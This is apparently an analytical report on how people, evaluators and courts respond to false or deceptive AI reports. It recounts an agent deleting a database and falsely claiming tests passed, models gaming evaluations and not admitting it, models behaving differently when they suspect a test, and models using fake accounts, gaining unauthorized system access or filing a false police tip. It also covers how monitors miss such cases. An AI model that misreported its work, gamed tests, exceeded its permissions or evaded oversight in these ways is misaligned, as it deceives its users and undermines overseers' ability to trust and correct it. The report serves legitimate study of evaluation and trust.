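The last column is a rough counterpart of c, though ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities. One chatbot's sabotage clearly lowered opinions of all chatbots, and one AI's sabotage lowered opinions of all AIs. One human assistant's sabotage also lowered opinions of human assistants, and the difference between human assistants and chatbots was not statistically significant. Opinions of humanity as a whole did not fall.

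That result shouldn't be attributed to the name, because Manoli and colleagues changed three things between the studies: they named the assistant, widened the group, and asked every participant about both AIs and humans. Widening the group could explain the result by itself, since one office worker's bad behavior is weak evidence about people in general.

The "double standard" in the paper's title describes how far opinions moved. After reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs in general at 3.61 for bad conduct, while humans in general scored 4.05 even after the neutral story. People already expected humans to behave badly at times, so one more case hardly changed their minds. They expected better of AIs and had known far fewer AIs than humans. A Bayesian with the same expectations would also have reacted more strongly to the AI.

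How far the distrust spreads also depends on what the researchers ask. The expectation that AIs in general would do good things, such as helping someone in danger, fell only from 4.95 to 4.73.

In both studies, the trigger was sabotage and deception was only the motive. No participants rated whether they would believe an AI's reports, and the helpful liars in the coin experiment showed how far moral approval and belief can diverge. The general fall in the perceived honesty of AI assistants in the DISARM study is more relevant, though its cause is uncertain.

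### What Volkswagen's deception cost other car makers

Field evidence on the size of such losses comes from the car industry. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. An AI that behaved well only when it detected an evaluation would deceive its evaluators in much the same way.

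*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German car makers. One of its methods, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Consumers' valuation of the other German firms' vehicles fell by an average of $2,057, and those firms' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

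This evidence improves on the experiments because it involves a deliberate deception about test results and losses from real purchases. It shows that the spillover from deception can be large enough to matter to firms that had no part in it.

The percentage itself does not carry over to AI. Car sales reflect what people want to own, and a buyer may avoid a German car without doubting anything its maker has said about it. German manufacturers were also a familiar group with a shared image, and buyers could easily switch to Japanese or American cars. It is much less obvious which AI systems users would group together. They might blame one developer, all chatbots or all AI, and if they blamed all AI, they would have no unaffected system to switch to. Most people also buy a car every few years and cannot measure its emissions, whereas the engineer could test a rival's AI on code she understands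 and know within days whether her suspicion was fair.

### Inheriting a bad record

Distrust of a group can outlast the members who earned it. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) models a group in which outsiders see each member's track record only imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by the group. If outsiders could see every member's full record, the group's reputation would not matter.

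The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), applies the idea to corruption. Clients decide whether to give a supplier a valuable task or a less valuable one where cheating does less harm. Some suppliers are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who stay honest only if a good reputation is worth more to them than the gain from cheating.

Suppose that 50% of suppliers are honest, 10% are cheats and 40% are opportunists, and that a client discovers a supplier's past cheating half the time. She offers the valuable task only if she is at least 80% sure of honest treatment. If the opportunists have been behaving well, 95% of the suppliers with no known cheating will treat her honestly, so she offers them the task. If the opportunists have been cheating, the figure falls to 67%, so she doesn't offer the task to anyone.

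If a single temptation leads all the opportunists to cheat once, their records are no longer clean. They then have less to gain from honesty, and in Tirole's model they go on cheating. If new suppliers replace a tenth of the group each round, clients could not trust a clean-looking supplier again until the sixth round after the scandal, even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, because too many old offenders would still be passing as clean. A newcomer who is unwilling to wait that long starts cheating too. The next newcomers then face the same wait, and the group stays corrupt long after the original offenders have gone.

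In Tirole's model, a brief crackdown on corruption doesn't break this circle, because clients have no reason to trust the group's members again until the group has gone a minimum number of rounds without corruption.

A user who cannot tell which model wrote a report, or how that model has behaved elsewhere, is in the client's position. Such a user would distrust an honest new model because earlier models were deceptive. The comparison between models and suppliers is weaker, because a new model doesn't decide for itself whether it is worth being honest while waiting for trust to return. Its developer decides how much to spend on making it honest, and a large developer can wait longer than an individual supplier. A developer can also publish a separate record of each model's behavior. If outsiders can verify that record, it addresses the cause of the problem, which is that users lack information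 about individual models.

### New versions and old names

A sender with a bad record may prefer to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a model of an online community whose members meet in random pairs. If both members cooperate, each gets 1. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both try to exploit each other, each gets 0.

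Almost everyone cooperates when names are permanent, because the others can punish an exploiter in the next round. If new names are free, an exploiter can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A community can sustain cooperation by letting established members exploit newcomers some of the time. If a tenth of a large community leaves each round, this has to happen in almost six out of ten meetings between newcomers and established members, and the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers, including honest ones, is therefore unavoidable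 when members can freely change their names.

When a developer releases a new version of an AI, it may have fixed the problem rather than just changed the name. Suppose the engineer's trust in the old version fell to 16% after two false "safe" reports. She thinks a properly retrained version would deserve 95% again, while a renamed one would still deserve 16%. She should rely on the new version only if she is at least 58% sure that the retraining worked. An update notice restored trust in the AI in the shapes and animals experiment, but that kind of notice alone should not make her that sure.

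New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices until they have a record, and the developer of a new AI version could likewise offer a discount or a refund until that version has one. Friedman and Resnick find this kind of transfer more efficient than starting newcomers on low-stakes work, because someone else gains what the newcomer gives up. For code that could hurt people, starting with low-stakes work is still safer.

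Charging a fee for each new name would be simpler, but a fee high enough to deter rich members can shut out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted intermediary issues it, using encryption so that the intermediary never learns which identifier belongs to whom. Anyone who declines one reveals that they want to keep the option of starting again under a new name. A permanent public identifier for each AI model, linked to its developer, would serve the same purpose. The link would not need to be secret, since developers have no comparable claim to anonymity.

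A developer can also do the opposite, keeping a product name with an excellent record but putting a cheaper or less careful model behind it. The engineer's 95% would then describe a model she no longer uses. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) analyzes a similar problem in a model of firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see when a firm changes hands, there is always a market for names, and no equilibrium has only good firms buying the good names.

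### Who bears the loss

When users stop believing an AI, the developer loses sales, but it is much less clear that the model loses anything. The threat of lost credibility can therefore make a model more honest mainly by prompting the developer to act, such as by retraining, monitoring or withdrawing the model.

Tirole describes a similar arrangement in a car factory. Buyers don't know which workers built their car, so they punish the brand, and the firm dismisses workers who do poor work. This depends on the firm being able to observe workers individually. Otherwise, no worker would have a reputation to protect, and the firm could not build a reputation for quality. A developer that cannot detect its own models' lies is in the same position, however much it stands to lose.

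A model version that is about to be replaced has no future credibility to protect, as in the last round of a repeated game, but a long-lived developer does. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) finds that business owners near retirement work as hard for their reputation as young ones if they can sell the firm's name. A developer passes its name on to the next version, so it has the same reason to keep the outgoing one honest. The paper also finds that letting clients see when names change hands can leave society worse off. Full openness about which model is operating under a name might therefore do harm, although the engineer needs that information to know whose record she is relying on.

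How far distrust spreads determines how much of the loss falls on the developer that could have prevented the lie. Suppose a lie earns a developer 5 and costs AI companies a total of 20 in lost business. If users blame only that developer, it bears the full 20 and ends up 15 worse off. If they blame all AI companies in proportion to their size and the developer has a fifth of the market, it loses only 4 and ends up 1 better off. Its rivals lose the other 16, which gives them a reason to show how their systems differ.

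The loss might also be smaller than 5 if users distrust only the version that deceived them and the developer was about to retire it anyway. The incentive to be honest is strongest when users distrust the developer's later versions too, but not its competitors' systems.

Individual users have little reason to punish a developer by boycotting its other products. In the table above, another product from the same developer was still worth 0.44 per report after one unexplained false "safe". An engineer who boycotted that product would lose the 0.44 per report, while other people would get most of the benefit if the developer became more careful.

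## What users, evaluators and courts do after false AI reports

In the experiments, the stakes were small and the researchers chose what went wrong. Users of deployed systems, evaluators and courts can lose far more, and they often learn that a report was false without learning why. We know a good deal about how they responded, but it is much harder to say how much of that response was due to the falsehood itself, because we have no comparison case in which an AI caused the same damage and reported it honestly.

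### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded the business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and was posting about it. On July 18 he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

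Lemkin thought the agent's reports were possibly worse than the deletion. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes posts in which he wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it" and then lied again by claiming that the unit tests, which check small pieces of code, had passed. He found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain. The agent also told him that he couldn't roll back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway and got his data back.

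The events Lemkin called lying were of different kinds. Deleting the database broke an instruction but was not a report. The claim about the tests is the most likely to have been deception, since an agent that runs tests normally sees the results. Confirming this would require comparing the claim with what the agent had seen, but Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, according to The Stack. The claim about the rollback looks more like a mistake, because the agent may not have known what the platform could do and had nothing obvious to gain from saying the data was gone. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, a Replit spokesperson blamed hallucinations, which would make the false reports errors rather than deception.

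The evidence for intent came largely from the agent, and people who no longer believed what it said about its work were ready to believe what it said about its motives. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment", in a reply that Tom's Hardware quoted. The confession was right about the deletion, but the claim of panic was another unchecked report from the same source. The agent wrote it for an angry user who had demanded an explanation, and language models are good at producing the explanation that a question invites.

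Lemkin seems to have believed the agent about the rollback at first, although Replit's documentation said the feature covered databases. He had good reason to test the claim whatever he thought of the agent. A rollback discards later work, but if he valued the data at 100 and the loss from trying at 1, a 1% chance that the agent was wrong would have been enough to justify trying.

"I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin wrote, according to Analytics India Magazine. He later posted that AI coding tools, including Replit's, were constantly getting better and that the next six to nine months would be "awesome". These views are consistent if he distrusted the agent he had used but expected its successors to be different. We can't tell from either post how he treated the next report an agent gave him.

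Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable. He said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it touching their code. These changes reduce the damage a false report can do, but they do little to make the agent's reports more truthful. In the code example, reducing that damage was enough to make a doubtful AI's reports much more valuable.

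We can't tell from one angry customer how much the false reports hurt Replit, because he learned of the agent's disobedience, the apparent loss of his data and the false reports at about the same time. Replit might still have lost him if the agent had deleted the database and admitted it immediately.

### Surveys of people who have met false answers

Surveys cover more people, but they mostly ask about hallucinations, which are errors rather than deception unless other evidence suggests a purpose. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

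The 49% who answered "unchanged" may include people who had never encountered a hallucination, so the figure does not measure how many users forgive one. Only 68% of the users said they had encountered a hallucination, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. If the percentages all refer to the same people, between 25% and 72% of those who had definitely encountered a hallucination kept their trust intact. The lower figure assumes that everyone without a definite experience answered "unchanged", and the higher figure assumes that none of them did. Some people also had little trust to lose, such as one who had been very sceptical from the beginning.

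The 31% figure also has a problem, because a few respondents had never heard of hallucinations and apparently lost their trust during the survey, when they saw the example it contained. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. These respondents were reacting to learning about a type of error they may never have experienced, and their reaction resembles the effect of the warnings in the DISARM experiment.

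About 11% of users said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, adding that the figure was more like 70 to 80% when an answer had to be correct. Higher stakes change how sure a person needs to be before acting, as they did for the engineer, but they don't make an answer less likely to be true. The respondent seems to have used "trust" to mean reliance, as many people probably do in surveys.

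Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users and interviewed 12 of them. "Banal" deception means misleading output that requires no motive on the machine's part, and they explicitly excluded deliberate deception. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers, which 54% of respondents had encountered, and outdated information, which 42% had. Under the definitions in this report, nearly all of this is honest error, and some is just a poor answer.

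The interviews are more useful than the percentages because they show that trust rose as well as fell. People became more cautious after noticing inaccuracies, but some who had begun with little trust gained it as they discovered what ChatGPT was good for, even though they knew it sometimes misled them. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such gains are. Neither survey followed people over time, so both depend on respondents' memories of their earlier trust.

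### Why use can grow while trust falls

Programmers' use of AI tools has grown while their trust in them has fallen. In the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents in 2025 used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. The share who distrusted the accuracy of the output also rose, from 31% to 46%. In Google's 2025 DORA survey of software professionals, about 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote.

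These answers look contradictory only if people use an AI because they believe it. Suppose a function takes the engineer an hour to write, and checking an AI's version takes ten minutes. If the AI's version is right, she saves 50 minutes. If it's wrong, she has wasted ten and writes the function herself. With a chance p that it is right, she saves

60p − 10

minutes on average. Her trust could fall from 80% to 50% and she would still save 20 minutes each time, so she should keep using the AI until p drops below one in six. If checking took 45 minutes, the same fall in trust would turn a saving of 3 minutes into a loss of 15. Falling trust should therefore drive people away first from work that is hard to check, and a survey that asks only whether they use AI at all will miss it.

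The people answering the surveys also change. When an employer tells everyone to use AI, the new users are likely to include sceptics, which raises use and lowers users' average trust even if nobody changes their mind. People may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, and see more failures as a result. I put more weight on easy checking than on either of these explanations, but the surveys can't show how much each contributes.

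Many people do not check, however. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. The Stack's article on Replit mentions a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI assistants slowed experienced developers by 19% while the developers thought they were working faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the result still shows that heavy use of AI is poor evidence that its reports are worth having.

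### Good behavior from a model that suspects a test

As with audits, passing a test is weak evidence about a model that can recognize the test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

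Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model behaves well whether or not it is being tested, and she will approve its release only if she is at least 95% sure. If the model doesn't behave well regardless of testing, it misbehaves in 80% of the tests it fails to recognize and in none of those it recognizes.

If the model never recognizes a test, one pass raises the evaluator's confidence in it from 90% to 98%, and she approves it. If it recognizes 96% of tests, a pass raises her confidence only to 90.3%, which is too little to change her decision. A pass is no longer enough for her to approve the model once it recognizes more than about a third of tests.

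More test runs help an evaluator only if chance determines whether the model recognizes each one as a test. If a badly behaved model had an independent 4% chance of mistaking each of 100 runs for real use, it would pass all of them about 4% of the time, and a clean record would leave the evaluator more than 99% sure that the model behaves well. But a model probably recognizes a test because something in the scenario looks artificial. It would then recognize the same scenario every time, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from running it again.

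The 96% is not a recognition rate, though. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a closer measure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. I think the objection is right, because without that estimate readers know they should discount the results but not by how much.

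Even a refusal becomes hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs of an AISI test that invited models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Those refusals could reflect good character or a suspicion of being watched. The article also reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

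Developers and testers can disagree about why a model's test results improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness of being evaluated.

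A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a test, since it may do things there that it would otherwise refuse to do. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Evaluators therefore need to interpret bad results too, but they can hardly ignore them, because the models broke into real systems regardless of what they believed.

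### What outside testers could not conclude

Evaluators have also stopped relying on models' own accounts of how they got their results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating had attempted it in some cybersecurity tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

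AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model intended to deceive. Some models acknowledged the action but called it permitted, and they may have misunderstood the rules. Intent matters little when judging the score, which may overstate the model's ability either way.

AISI responded by having people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. Even so, it claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully, and it treats its counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds. The extra work delays results and can still leave them unreliable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

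Some limits on an evaluation come from the developer's role in it rather than from the model's honesty. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, and it refers readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. Anyone relying on the earlier summary therefore has to trust the developer to some extent, as well as the model and METR. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the page.

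OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion about its own tests. Its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and the company also monitors them during training and internal use. A model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test, although it still may.

### The model OpenAI did not release

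A bad test result keeps more of its value than a good one, because a model trying to look safe would have avoided it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict on the model's safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One was about staying within the scope that users had authorized, and the other was about reporting its actions.

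Only the second is about reports. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as trying to hide the truth about what it had or hadn't done during a task. "Trying" may be stronger than the evidence supports. A model's false account of its own actions is suspicious, but showing that it served a purpose would require a comparison like the one in *DecepEval*.

OpenAI already had tests of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on September 3, 2026, covers deception in coding and a broken search tool. A broken tool is useful because the tester knows in advance that any claim of a successful search is false.

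After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and use the same underlying model for further research, according to a summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report by Davis (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models in the series. The card has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

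OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a major product by holding the model back. Under Spence's logic of costly signals, this makes its statement that the model was deceptive more credible than a statement that a model was safe would have been. The decision doesn't show how users respond to deception, because the public never used the model. OpenAI was also responding to two failures, and we don't know whether it would have held the model back for false reports alone.

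### What Anthropic changed after its incidents

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, using link shorteners to evade a limit on one of its tools, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It notified the government agencies involved and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

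Most of these were unauthorized actions in which nobody was told anything false, but the forms are an exception. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October 2026. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Their complaint was about the developer's reporting, and they would have made it even if the model had filled in the form by mistake.

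A developer's account of its own incidents can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorized access, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them while assembling material for METR and found a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious.

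The first count looks like an honest mistake, and Anthropic corrected it publicly. Evidence on scientists who report their own errors suggests that a company should lose little trust by doing this. The remaining weakness is that a Claude model searched for misconduct by Claude models, so they might share a blind spot or a reason not to report misconduct. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it catches similar cases but weaker evidence that it catches subtler ones.

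Anthropic also lowered its confidence in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had previously rated it very low, and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes. This is roughly what the engineer does when she revises h, except that the change from "very low" to "low" doesn't give outsiders a number they can use.

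AISI also stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 access under the earlier practice. Like Replit's separate databases, the restrictions at AISI and Anthropic limit the damage a misbehaving model can do. They may also make tests less like real use, and so easier for models to recognize.

### False in one thing, false in everything

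Courts had to decide what to do with a liar's other statements long before AI. The maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything", allows or requires them to reject all of a witness's testimony once part of it proves false. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court wrote that courts were bound to apply it when a witness spoke falsely about a fact on which he could not be presumed to be mistaken. Story's condition depends on whether the speaker could have been honestly wrong, the same question the work log was used to answer in the code example.

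The usual American version today is milder. Jurors who find that a witness lied about something important may disregard the rest of the testimony or believe the parts that convince them. The rule doesn't apply to memory slips or to lies about trivial matters.

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence in the early twentieth century, considered the maxim worthless. He argued that it is false as a generalization, because people who lie about one thing often tell the truth about another, and unnecessary as a jury instruction, because jurors may disbelieve a witness anyway. India's Supreme Court held in *Nisar Ali* (1957) that the maxim was only a rule of caution, and the American appeals judge Richard Posner called it discredited in *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), an asylum case.

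The disagreement is over how much a lie on one subject predicts lies on others. Sobel's enemy has a reason to lie about everything, so one lie is enough to discredit the rest of what he says. But a witness who lies about where he was, to conceal an affair, may have no reason to lie about the car crash he saw there. If he is honest except when the truth is embarrassing, a better rule is to discount what he says on embarrassing subjects. The *DecepEval* results suggest that current AI models are more like this witness, since their honesty varied so much with what was at stake. An engineer who catches an AI lying about whether it finished a job should distrust its other accounts of its own work, but may have less reason to distrust its explanation of a sorting algorithm.

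In another asylum case, *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), a federal appeals court adopted a compromise that suits AI reports well. It held that one false document or one piece of false testimony may discredit the rest of an applicant's uncorroborated evidence. Evidence with independent support keeps its weight. The court also recognized exceptions, such as when the falsehood concerned a side issue or someone had lied to escape persecution.

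### Fabricated citations

Lawyers have passed many false AI reports on to courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes.

Nothing suggests that ChatGPT had a purpose in inventing the cases. The lawyers were careless to file the brief unread, but they then kept standing by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel found that this was bad faith and imposed a $5,000 fine. Like the accountant in the interview experiment, the lawyers turned a failure of competence into one of honesty by how they responded to the accusation. The judge also wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper.

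Other courts have mostly taken the same approach, letting lawyers use AI but holding them responsible for its output. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite, to confirm that they exist. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas went further in 2023 and required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result against traditional sources. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who cite fictitious cases risk referral to their regulator and, in serious cases, contempt proceedings. In one of the two cases it considered, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research, and his solicitor had relied on it.

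Citations suit this treatment because anyone with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two, and the opposing side has good reason to do so. Once a lawyer has confirmed that a decision exists and supports the argument, it doesn't matter that an unreliable machine suggested it. Much of what AI systems report, such as a claim that a large program has no security flaws, can't be checked so quickly.

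A court can reject a whole report even when the error in it was honest. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a case about a Minnesota law on AI-generated deepfakes, an expert on misinformation submitted a sworn declaration containing citations that an AI model had made up. Judge Laura Provinzino called his explanation plausible but held that the false citations had shattered his credibility with the court. She excluded the entire declaration, including the parts nobody had shown to be wrong, and did not let the state file a corrected one. Her ruling was harsher than the modern maxim, which requires a deliberate falsehood. It makes sense if the court was relying on the expert to judge sources carefully, because the invented citations were direct evidence of how much care he had taken.

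The penalties have grown. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the case over fabricated citations and observed that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not deterring people. When a lawyer believes the citations are real, a larger fine will work only if it makes him look them up. The audit model would predict strong deterrence, since an opponent is likely to find a fabricated case and the lawyer could lose his career, but it describes someone who knowingly weighs the gain from a lie against the risk.

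It is unclear whether the sanctions have worked. Courts had identified hundreds of filings with fabricated citations by the end of 2025, but more lawyers were using AI by then and more opponents were looking for its mistakes, so the total could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. To measure the effect, someone would have to check a random sample of filings from before and after the sanctions, including the many that nobody challenged.

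## Tests of ways to check AI reports

A check can tell the engineer whether one report is true, or it can change her opinion of the AI that wrote it. The test in the code example did only the first, which made reports from an AI she doubted more useful. Researchers have now tried several kinds of check on real AI systems, and the ones that require the least trust in the AI also reveal the least about its character.

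### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so experts can keep the checker small and examine it closely. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

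Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, so nobody has to read the proof's 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader only needs to confirm that the final statement matches Fermat's claim (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

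Few programs have a one-line description of what they should do, but one option is to prove modest properties of many programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of strange inputs. That method checks only the inputs it runs, whereas a proof covers every input up to a set size.

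According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which the testing programs call the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

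Formally verifying software now takes far less human effort. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, once took experts 20 person-years. The new proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library, more than any team could have written by hand.

But a library that silently turned every file into the wrong text would satisfy the theorem, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs also apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. On October 30, 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first such proof for a complete x86 program under Linux. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proving things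 about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

Proofs about a program still rely on a model of the machine, and judging whether that model is accurate takes an expert. An analysis by the Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind one set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. They include the correctness of Lean's core, the correctness of the translation of the official RISC-V specification, and the consistency of memory. Lean also allows axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. An AI that could not prove a difficult step might add it as an axiom, so the engineer should have Lean list the axioms behind any theorem she relies on, which takes seconds.

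Testing can help with that judgment. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. They compared each copy with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work, but it may have had the same blind spots as the first if both ran on the same model. The agents have finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of the code that needs checking, so engineers have no proof to rely on for the rest. The agents have also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

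### Who decides what to prove

If the AI writes the theorem as well as the proof, its choice of theorem is another report that the user has to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the result had to meet, so the verifier had confirmed only basics, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied the result to a separate description of the task.

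A report that such a program "passed verification" would be true but would mislead most readers. Nobody needed to intend this, because the original method's instructions gave the model an example with no such condition, and the model followed it. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that their 1.9% is not a count of the meaningful proofs, because a program can state a sensible condition without referring to a separate description.

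A program can also meet a stated condition that is too weak. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the condition requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. They checked how often this matters in their own system, which always ties the proof to a description of the task. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed tests that the system had not been given.

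The engineer needs code to be at least 90% likely to be safe. If failing one of those tests meant that the code was unsafe, she would lose 0.15 per program by deploying the verified programs in the first set and 0.48 per program in the second. If she also ran her ordinary test on the second set, she would instead gain 0.49 per program after deducting 0.1 for the test, provided that it still caught 80% of the unsafe programs. A proof of the wrong property is therefore best treated as one more imperfect test.

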